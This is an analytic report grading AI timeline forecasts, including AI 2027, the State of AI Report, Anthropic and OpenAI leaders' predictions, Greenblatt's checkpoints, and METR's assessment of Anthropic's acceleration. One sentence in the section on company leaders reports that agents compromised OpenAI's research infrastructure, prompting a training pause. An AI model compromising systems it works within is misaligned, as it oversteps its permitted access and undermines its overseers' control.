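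The multiplier of 0.17 for AI's effect on research is misleading because the authors later revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the speed-up rises from 20% to 50% in the scenario but actually rose from 5% to 25%. Progress would be (25 − 20)/(50 − 20), or 0.17, measured from the scenario's starting value, and (25 − 5)/(50 − 20), or 0.67, measured from the true one. The February grading uses the original starting value, so a mistake about early 2025 appears as slow progress afterwards. The grading discusses five kinds of measure, and if they had equal weight, this choice alone would lower the overall figure by about ten percentage points.

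### Why the estimate rose

In July 2026 the authors raised their estimate to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and the type of average. Part of the increase came from new data, but the group had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The change from 65% to 75% therefore doesn't show how much AI progress sped up.

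Revenue is the clearest case of actual results exceeding the scenario's forecast. According to Todd, the largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. That was already more than the $55 billion the scenario gives for the end of the year. In the spring, Lifland judged that valuations had caught up and were about on trend.

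The largest numerical error was about public opinion. The forecasters expected Americans to become much more concerned about AI, but concern hardly changed in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They suspect the survey was a bad measure, since AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier.

The authors turn the pace into a date by stretching the time between the scenario's publication, in April 2025, and the start of 2027, when OpenBrain is close to automating coding:

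$$\text{date} = 2025.25 + \frac{2027 - 2025.25}{\text{pace}}$$

At 90% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder arrives in March 2027. At 75% it arrives in the summer of 2027, and at 65% at the end of that year. The exact pace therefore matters less than it seems to, at least for this milestone, and the assumption that the pace will stay constant matters more. In February the forecasters expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. Allowing for this moved the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence, previously placed between late 2027 and mid-2029, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

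The authors also graded the claims without numbers and judged most of those about 2025 to be on pace. Agents that can order food or book travel did appear in mid-2025, and few people used them. But the race between American companies was closer than in the scenario, with a lead of at most two months instead of three to nine. The scenario's chapter for mid-2026 was largely wrong. In it, China's government begins merging the country's AI projects and directs most new chips to one site. The chapter was nearly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones, as the actual gap was about seven months.

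### What the critics say

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% comes mostly from benchmark scores, data centres and other indirect measures, while AI's effect on AI research, which drives the rest of the scenario, had a multiplier of only 17%. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the low figure reflects their revised starting point, and that revenue, a fairly direct measure of what AI is worth to its users, was ahead of the scenario. Both replies are reasonable. But Lifland also conceded that nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the grade for the variable that matters most to the forecast is a comparison of the scenario's original guess with a revised one.

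A reader of the same post made the more basic objection that *AI 2027* is two stories. In the first, AI improves at roughly its recent rate until early 2027. In the second, it takes over most office work in a short time. The first could prove accurate even if the second doesn't. A result that believers and sceptics both expected can't favour either side. The grades are evidence against the view that AI was about to stall, but much weaker evidence against the view that steady progress will continue without an explosion.

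Kokotajlo and his colleagues partly agree. They wrote in *AI 2027* that their forecast up to the end of 2026 relied heavily on extending straight lines and was much better grounded than what followed. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower. When Collier asked how much the success of his 2021 post should make her trust the new scenario, Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The new scenario covers a shorter time but includes more technological revolutions, which he expected to make it harder to get right.

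Some critics mistrust the format. Marcus wrote in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that parts of the scenario reminded him of a thriller. A vivid story can make readers generous when they check it from memory. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, put reality only about a month behind the scenario. Self-grading is a reason for suspicion, but the authors, who had more numbers to work with than the outside reviewer, calculated a few months later that reality was much further behind.

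Forecasters at the company FutureSearch were better placed than most to judge the scenario fairly, because they had contributed a more cautious forecast to its appendix. They had expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to delay a superhuman coder until 2032. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), one of them found an unnerving number of similarities between the scenario and the news, and moved the date to 2031. A one-year revision is small given that reaction, but it seems about right if the similarities mostly concern the first of the two stories.

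### The State of AI Report's separate predictions

The annual State of AI Report avoids some of these problems because its predictions are independent of one another and each comes due within about a year, so graders don't have to judge how fast a scenario is unfolding. Overall, 48% of its predictions were fully correct, but the results varied a good deal from year to year. With half credit for partial hits, they range from 44% for the predictions made in 2018 to 75% for those made in 2019. The latest ten, made in 2025, produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

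The State of AI Report's editors say that their misses have more to do with timing than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, and had to mark this wrong a year later, though it came true soon afterwards. Yearly predictions and scenarios are graded differently mainly in how lateness counts. A yearly prediction that comes true late is a miss, but the same error in a scenario only lowers the pace multiplier, which can be 75% even if every event happens late. The report's 48% therefore can't be compared with the 65% for *AI 2027*.

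Its editors also wrongly expected investors to stop funding humanoid robots. They have sometimes identified the right trend but named the wrong company, as in a prediction about Apple and AI that runs on phones. A scenario with invented companies can't make that mistake. OpenBrain stands for whichever company is ahead, so its revenue could be checked against OpenAI's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026.

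Separate predictions don't have to fit together, so a reader learns little about how the forecaster thinks one development leads to another. Kokotajlo says writing a full story sometimes shows him that an outcome is more plausible than he had thought, or that he can't fill the gaps in its plot. He also says the method raised questions that nobody was asking in 2021, such as what chatbots would say about their own feelings and how companies would try to control what they said.

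### Whether success with technology carries over to politics

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that forecasters such as Kokotajlo earned their reputations while AI's course depended mostly on technical factors. They did well by taking trend lines seriously when others thought the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo expects politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture to matter more from now on, and these forecasters have a worse record in those areas. Trend lines can't show whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whom voters will blame for lost jobs.

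The misses in both scenarios support this. In the first, the propaganda surge and the divided internet never came. In the second, China hasn't merged its AI companies, and the public hasn't become as concerned as forecast. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* also supports this. It records one clear miss, Aschenbrenner's claim that open models would fade, which mattered to his argument about competition between countries.

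In FutureSearch's examples, by contrast, events came sooner than the scenario predicted. In the scenario, the American military expands its contracts with the leading AI company in late 2026, and in 2027 officials push aside people sympathetic to AI safety and consider emergency powers over the industry. Anthropic actually signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In February 2026 the defence secretary declared the company a supply chain risk because it refused to lift some restrictions on the use of its models, and the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. A judge later blocked the designation.

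These similarities are striking but loose. In the scenario, officials sideline individuals, not a whole company, and most of the real events happened about a year earlier than the scenario predicted. FutureSearch also looked for matches after the fact and didn't count the claims that failed. The examples show a good sense of what kind of conflict was coming, which falls short of a correct forecast but deserves more credit than Nardo gives it.

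The State of AI Report has graded enough political predictions for a rough test. With half credit for partial hits, its predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 38% on both geopolitics and investment, and 67% on policy. These 14 predictions scored 50% overall, compared with 56% for its 24 predictions about research and hardware. The six-point difference is too small to be meaningful with so few predictions, and predictions about the AI industry's behaviour scored highest, at 75%. This suggests that the weakness Nardo describes may be limited to certain subjects, such as deals between companies and decisions by a few powerful people.

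Revenue also complicates the argument, because it is an economic quantity with a clear trend. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. Forecasters who expected that growth to slow would have been more accurate if they had extrapolated the trend.

Nardo adds that forecasts are becoming less precise. In 2021 Kokotajlo described a single future after a weekend's work, whereas *AI 2027*, which had a team behind it and looked only two years ahead, came with wide probability distributions and two endings. Nardo thinks this is because the outcome now depends more on politics. The two endings do split over a decision about whether to slow down, but Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute most of their uncertainty about dates to a technical question, how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. The 2021 story also stopped in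 2026, before AI automates its own development. Kokotajlo had intended to continue it, and the later years would probably have been less precise too.

Nardo's point that the AI Futures Project treats the political response as outside its model is better supported. The group acknowledged in August that it had never been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention, and that some members had assumed there would be none. Its forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

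Predicting the actual year therefore also requires forecasting whether governments or companies will slow AI development, and the people who are good at extending trend lines may not be the best ones to ask about that. Superforecasters made their reputations on political questions, so Nardo's argument is a reason to give more weight to their views on a possible slowdown, despite their poor record on AI benchmarks.

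## Forecasts by AI company leaders and staff

AI company leaders often talk about the future, but few of their forecasts include both a date and a milestone clear enough to grade. The most useful ones come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the dates for some of these have now passed.

### How firmly Anthropic predicted powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In the blog post announcing them, the company wrote that it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027" and credited the forecast to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research checked the essay and found that Amodei had made a weaker claim, that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic was also less definite in the recommendations than in the blog post, writing that powerful AI could arrive "as soon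 as late 2026 or 2027". But it also stated there, without hedging, that someone would build powerful AI during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.

These wordings imply different probabilities. Greenblatt thought "we expect" sounded like more than 50% and "could" sounded like about 25%. He read the sentence about the administration as perhaps 80% by January 2029. For his test, he assumed Anthropic meant about 50% by early 2027, and his own estimate was about 6%.

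If the date passes without powerful AI, that will be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement. The Bayes factor in Greenblatt's favour will be about 1.9 (0.94/0.5) if Anthropic meant a 50% chance, and about 1.25 if it meant only 25%. If powerful AI does arrive by then, the evidence will favour Anthropic by about eight to one on the 50% reading.

Greenblatt also had to decide what would count as powerful AI. Amodei had described AI with Nobel-level ability that could do anything a person can do through a computer and run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt took this to imply that the AI could do practically all AI research without human help, practically all the remote research work of a typical company or lab in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He would call the forecast clearly wrong if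 AI obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027.

Part of Amodei's description has already come true. AI now regularly proves unsolved mathematical theorems, which was one of his examples. But as of December 2026, AI has none of Greenblatt's three abilities.

### Ninety percent of code

Amodei made a much shorter-term forecast in March 2025. He said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (June to September 2025), and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all code.

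Greenblatt concluded that Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code had not come true on time, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. By autumn, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff added to shared repositories, and a larger share of their single-use scripts. Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. He was far off if he meant all the world's code, but if he meant Anthropic's, he was probably early by months rather than years, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

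Even a correct forecast of how much code AI would write would have implied a smaller productivity gain than it seemed to. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's employees said AI sped up their work by only 20 to 40%, although it wrote much of their code. When a reader of Redwood Research's blog questioned Greenblatt's guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, Greenblatt replied that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

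### OpenAI's goals for an intern and a researcher

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called these "internal goals" and said the company might be quite wrong about the dates.

A goal is different from a forecast. A manager may set a date the team has a 20% chance of meeting because an ambitious deadline makes people work harder, or one it will almost certainly meet because the company wants to announce a success. The manager could honestly set either date without it being their median forecast. Unless OpenAI says how likely it thought it was to meet each goal, outsiders can check whether it did but can't use the result to measure its calibration.

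In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal. OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with the definition, which allows human direction and sets no success rate.

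The figures OpenAI published on November 18, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), are a stricter test because they cover tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, but 25% for complex code that runs finished models.

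A human intern who completed a third of their day-long assignments unaided would probably need a lot of supervision, though few interns can work on several assignments at once around the clock. OpenAI met the goal on time by its own definition, but a grader who required the system to finish most multi-day tasks alone would mark the goal as missed.

The 2028 goal is harder to assess. If the odds of unaided success keep growing as they did from March to October, both success rates will be about 92% by March 2028. This extrapolation could be too high, because part of the recent rise may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. A system with those success rates would be excellent at day-long tasks, but an AI researcher also has to decide what to work on, and OpenAI's staff still criticised their agents' research judgement in interviews. When the company sampled ideas behind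 GPT-6 Astra, staff credited them to people, but they said AI had helped to generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Greenblatt's checkpoints for 2026

In November 2025 Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had made no predictions for the months before early 2027, apart from the claim about code. He supplied some himself by supposing that a company would finish training powerful AI at the start of March 2027 and working backwards.

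He took the order of events from the *AI 2027* scenario, because he thought Anthropic expected a similar course. In October 2025 AI seemed to him about as capable as the scenario has it in June 2025. He placed powerful AI halfway between two of the scenario's milestones, at a point it reaches in September 2027, which is 27 months later. Anthropic's forecast allowed ten months less, so each stage had to take about

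$$\frac{27-10}{27} \approx 0.6$$

times as long as in the scenario. For example, the six months between a superhuman coder and powerful AI became about three and a half.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Half of engineering tasks that take 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
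| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | | Practically all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Practically all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

A speed-up of 5 here means AI is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers think, type and talk five times faster. Task lengths are how long the tasks would take a competent engineer who has the right skills but doesn't know the particular code.

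This path requires almost six doublings in eight months, from 1.5 hours in October to two working weeks in June. In the discussion of his post on LessWrong, Greenblatt wrote that the timeline needed doubling times of less than a month, while he expected about five and a half months. Several readers of the Redwood Research post thought the progress he forecast was too slow.

He himself expected December 2026 to look like March 2026 on the path, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast and AI typically completing tasks nearly a day long. He based this mainly on METR's trend, which gave time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. He assumed that horizons on a company's own engineering tasks would be about half as long as METR's.

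Greenblatt considered several ways progress could beat the trend. AI might speed up its own development, but he estimated that even making engineers ten times faster would make AI progress only about 70% faster. A breakthrough might change the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large happened about once a decade. He was more sympathetic to the argument that AI had gone from barely doing software engineering on its own to being fairly good at it in eighteen months, so another eighteen might be enough to automate the job. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

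### The score in December 2026

| Measure | Path to powerful AI, December 2026 | Greenblatt's forecast, December 2026 | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | Many months or more | 16 hours | About 40 hours |
| METR's 80% time horizon | | 3 hours | Reached 3 hours in April |
| Length of company tasks that AI completes half the time | Practically any length | Nearly a day | A little over 2 hours at OpenAI in October |
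| Speed-up of research engineers | More than 5 times | 1.75 times | Estimates from 1.04 to 4 times |
| Research engineering automated | Yes | No | No |

AI has fallen well behind the path. One of Greenblatt's examples for June was that AI would usually succeed at writing production-ready software to run a large model on an unfamiliar type of chip. Four months later, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only a quarter of their tasks in that general area. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That is rapid growth, but 26% is far short of the path's level for December, which was practically all engineering, and Claude still worked under human supervision when it led.

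Greenblatt's own forecast was too low on METR's measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a spring model, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, so AI reached his year-end figure more than half a year early. According to Todd, AI also reached three hours at 80% success in April. A reader on LessWrong had argued for a doubling time of 3.45 months, which would give a horizon of about three days by December 2026. This proved much more accurate than Greenblatt's five and a half months. Part of the reader's evidence came from inside the companies: gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad by unreleased models from OpenAI and Google, and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he expected AI to move from multi-hour to multi-day tasks in 2026.

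Greenblatt may have been too optimistic about real work inside a company, though. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace Greenblatt expected, but it was still far below the eight or so hours he forecast for December. The problem seems to be his assumption that the horizon on company work would be half the horizon on METR's tasks. If the best models had a horizon of 40 hours on METR's tasks, the ratio at OpenAI was closer to one eighteenth.

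The comparison is rough. A researcher who steps in may be saving time rather than rescuing a failed task, so counting only unaided successes could understate agents' abilities. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, while Greenblatt meant a random sample of engineering tasks, which would presumably be harder for AI. A small outside test also suggests that benchmark results overstate performance at work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, its staff tried six models in November on real tasks from their jobs. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that top Epoch's capabilities index.

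The speed-up of engineers is the hardest measure to score. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4x in April, which would put the company ahead of the path's June checkpoint. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* mentions a private estimate by Greenblatt of only 1.7x, which covers all the labor that goes into AI research. That is below the path's March checkpoint and about the speed-up he had expected for engineering in December.

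### How Greenblatt changed his mind

Greenblatt had written down in advance how different outcomes should change people's views. If 2026 followed the path through June, he would give a 20% chance of fully automated AI research by early 2027. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the path, he would shorten his timelines, and he thought Anthropic should lengthen its own.

The second case is roughly what happened, and he did shorten his timelines. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. The title refers to large software projects whose results a computer can check easily. He now expected AI to complete half of such projects by the end of 2026, even ones that would take a person years or decades, provided they needed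 few new ideas. Five months earlier, he had expected AI to manage one such project, rebuilding a programming language's compiler from scratch, only late in its progress toward powerful AI. On these tasks, the argument from recent experience had predicted progress better than the trend had.

It was his second change of direction in a year. In August 2025, Greenblatt's post on GPT-5 had moved him away from very short timelines.

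Greenblatt did not accept Anthropic's survey result of a fourfold productivity gain, as the title of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. Greenblatt guessed that people really working five times faster would be enough. He thought a true fourfold gain would already have brought the company close to doubling its pace, and he didn't believe it had.

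METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. By Greenblatt's conversion, that speed-up would require people to work almost five times faster, which was the path's checkpoint for September. So either AI helps more than OpenAI's success rates suggest, or improvement on well-defined tasks exaggerates overall progress. The speed-up may also be smaller than estimated, since the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

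### Whether leaders are too optimistic

In his October review, Todd concluded that, for the most part, only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He wrote that someone would have done well to assume that what leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. The best-defined forecasts from the two companies loosely fit this pattern.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
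|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Late |
| AI moves to multi-day tasks (Altman) | Autumn 2025 | 2026 | Right on METR's tasks, not yet for most work at OpenAI |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's definition |
| AI makes very small discoveries (OpenAI) | November 2025 | 2026 | Far too cautious |
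| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Well behind |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Autumn 2025 | March 2028 | Open |

The forecast about discoveries is an exception to Todd's finding. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. In spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, Pachocki was disappointed with the pace and promised big leaps. His promise was too vague to score, but the results in mathematics a few months later were a leap.

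Todd's finding is best treated as a rule of thumb. It covers 18 months in which AI progress was faster than most people expected, and a leader who always predicts fast progress will look accurate in such a period. The result also depends on which remarks a grader counts, since leaders make many and hedge most of them. Todd had some stake in the answer too, because critics of his 2025 article had accused him of believing the hype from company leaders.

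It is also unclear how to apply the rule to distant dates. Changing six months to six to 18 could mean multiplying leaders' waiting times by up to three. AI would then write 90% of code, as Amodei forecast, by September 2026, which seems about right for the leading companies. But Anthropic's two-year wait for powerful AI would become up to six years, ending in March 2031. If the rule instead means adding up to a year to any forecast, powerful AI should arrive by early 2028. The first reading is safer because forecast errors usually grow with distance, but it allows for a larger error than "only a little" suggests.

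### Money, belief and better information

Company leaders benefit when investors, customers and potential employees believe that powerful AI is near. Outsiders therefore have good reason to discount what leaders say, but this incentive doesn't explain all of their statements. A reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out that Anthropic was projecting revenue of only $70 billion for 2028, which seemed far too low for a company that would have a "country of geniuses" by then. Others replied that nobody can fit such an event into a financial forecast, or that companies set low targets so they can beat them.

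By September 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion, so its revenue projection looks much too low, whereas its forecast for powerful AI was too optimistic. Incentives may account for both errors. Investors punish a company for missing its revenue target, but hardly anyone punishes it for missing a date for powerful AI. If so, outsiders should give more weight to forecasts that companies are penalised for getting wrong.

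Leaders also say things that don't help them sell. On the same weekend that OpenAI announced its research intern, Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Warning that a product is dangerous could also advertise how powerful it is, but the request for binding rules was probably not meant to attract investors.

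Selection is probably a bigger problem than dishonesty, because AI companies attract believers and the boldest get the most attention. Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic, Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark, who expected powerful AI as early as the official date, though he thought many expected it only somewhat later. If private test results had clearly pointed to early 2027, more of the staff who saw them should have agreed. Another reader of his post suspected that the date was an outdated company position that nobody had officially withdrawn. In early 2026 Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors without human help, a looser claim than the original.

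Leaders have information outsiders lack, and it seems to help most with near-term forecasts. When Altman predicted multi-day tasks, his company had unreleased models and knew what it planned to train next. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI depended on research nobody had done yet, so seeing the next model early helped much less.

AI company leaders and staff can also help make their forecasts come true. OpenAI could give its automated researcher more staff and computing power if the project fell behind, which no outsider can do. Leaders can slow work down too. In July 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of possible dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week the computing power allocated to that class of models fell by 59%, but other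 models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI still announced its intern on schedule. This control makes a company more likely to meet its goals than an outsider's forecast of the same event would suggest, but it isn't enough when a goal requires a scientific idea that nobody has had.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said its conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Acting on expectations is sensible for a safety policy, because precautions that begin only after the acceleration may come too late. The statement also deserves more weight than a remark in an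 interview, since a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. But it is still a forecast about models that outsiders haven't seen, and it gives no date or probability.

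## What outsiders cannot see, and how much it matters

Forecasters outside the companies work mainly from five kinds of evidence, which reach them at different speeds and with different gaps.

| Evidence | When outsiders get it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Released models and their test scores | Weeks to months after training ends | Unreleased models and failed experiments |
| Chips and data centres | Often before the company can use them | How the company divides its computing power |
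| Revenue and company filings | Usually within weeks or a few months | Research plans and internal use |
| Published research | Months or years after the work, if ever | Most findings that would help a competitor |
| Conversations with staff | Sometimes within days | Most commercial secrets |

Computing power is the easiest thing to track. Data centres take so long to build that outsiders often know about one before it starts running, and *AI 2027*'s predictions about computing power in 2025 were mostly on pace. How a company uses its chips is much harder to find out. It can use them to train its next model, run experiments or serve customers, and the choice affects how fast its models improve.

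Revenue figures are fairly complete but easy to misread. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate rises too, even if neither company speeds up.

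Outsiders can also wait a long time for a good measurement of a model they already have. METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models by May 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues didn't publish results on harder tasks until November. Companies have more models to test, but they also need hard enough tests, so insiders lack some of the same information.

A released model may do more inside the company that made it than outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks companies run their own AI with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as outside users have. The figure is a rough estimate, but even a 1,000-fold gap would make the public's experience with a model a poor guide to what it does for the company.

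### What companies have kept to themselves

OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris uses this case and others to judge how much outsiders miss. Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, where Greenblatt also works.

Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave a probability of about 7% to the result that AI went on to reach on MMLU. In August 2022, midway through the tournament, while participants were discussing the question, OpenAI's staff could have run the test on a model that scored 86.4% when it was released in March 2023. Forecasting skill could not have given participants that information.

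The work behind o1 stayed private for longer. OpenAI had a project called Q* by November 2023 and released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024. Early knowledge of o1 would probably have helped a long-range forecaster more than early knowledge of GPT-4, because time horizons began to grow faster in 2024 and longer reasoning was one likely cause. OpenAI's researchers had a reason to expect that change, which outsiders could not have predicted by extrapolating the old trend.

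In 2022 Google DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between making a model bigger and training it on more data. People at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the result, and Shlegeris thinks it would have been useful for predicting AI progress. Many earlier models were too big for the data they were trained on, so developers could get better models without more computing power. A forecaster who didn't know this would have underestimated the next generation of models.

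Some secrets suggest slower progress. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff also learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks wouldn't be enough for massive gains. Some forecasters with short timelines were counting on such gains, so knowing this would have led them to predict later dates.

Outsiders can sometimes see a jump in capability but not its cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which produced such a jump in the spring of 2026. Anthropic attributed the identifiable gains to its human researchers, not to help from AI, and said it had confirmed this by interviewing them. It called this its most direct evidence but the one it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal the research. It shared some of those details with external reviewers. Forecasters without that access had to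 guess whether the jump was a lasting change or the one-off benefit of an unusually large model.

### A crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead

To estimate the insider's advantage, Shlegeris compares joining a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and learning what an employee learns, with having a crystal ball that shows him everything he will know $n$ months from now. His median guess is that the two would be equally useful to him at $n = 2.5$, and the AI company staff he asked gave similar answers.

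How much an outsider would gain by joining a frontier AI company depends on what they already hear from people who work at one. Shlegeris talks to researchers at these companies all the time. Those he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others occasionally let slip what seem to be important secrets. Someone who relies on the news would gain more by joining than he would.

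He also measures usefulness for making AI go well, rather than accuracy about dates. Of the three areas he considers, he ranks safety work and corporate attitudes first. Employees know far more than outsiders about how companies train a model's character, for example, and how colleagues react to signs that a model is misbehaving. This knowledge helps predict whether AI will be safe, but it hardly helps predict when AI will reach a milestone.

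The second area is what models can do. Companies now release models soon after training them, because waiting could let a competitor go first. Anthropic initially held back Mythos, but it still published test results a month after its staff began using the model. The third area is algorithms and model design, where Shlegeris thinks companies have few important secrets left. His main evidence is that open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, aren't far behind the best closed ones despite being trained with less computing power and worse data. He admits that this comparison favors the open models, since their makers probably trained them partly on the closed models' output.

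Employees also lack some information, because they learn about rivals' work mostly from rumours and announcements, and companies restrict what one team can find out about another. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee still has more than half of the chief executive's information advantage over a researcher like him. But private knowledge didn't prepare people for some of the biggest events. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even those who built it, and DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most staff at American companies had expected.

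A small piece of evidence from November suggests the lead in capability is even shorter than 2.5 months. METR published a chart of Anthropic's models that included unreleased ones, and dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones. These two scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public models, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. If they were other versions of the same underlying models, as dprkay assumes, Anthropic wasn't hiding much on those dates. But two models can't show how far ahead the company is at other times.

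Shlegeris expects the gap to shrink further in the near term and then perhaps grow a great deal. If one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it well ahead, the company no longer has to release its best model to keep its customers and could reserve that model for its own research. Companies may also sell finished applications in which users can't tell what the underlying model is doing. And a gap of the same number of months represents more progress when progress is faster. In 2.5 months, time horizons grow 28% if they double every seven months and about 62% if they double every 3.6 months.

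### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 5 is the best evidence so far of what outsiders learn when a company gives them internal access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the project from August 12 to October 29. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and training compute. METR took no money from Anthropic but got free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Mowshowitz quotes METR's own list of the information it studied, which also includes Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

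METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate.

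The result depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would mean that part of the acceleration isn't real.

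METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and allowed METR to tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on what was missing. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

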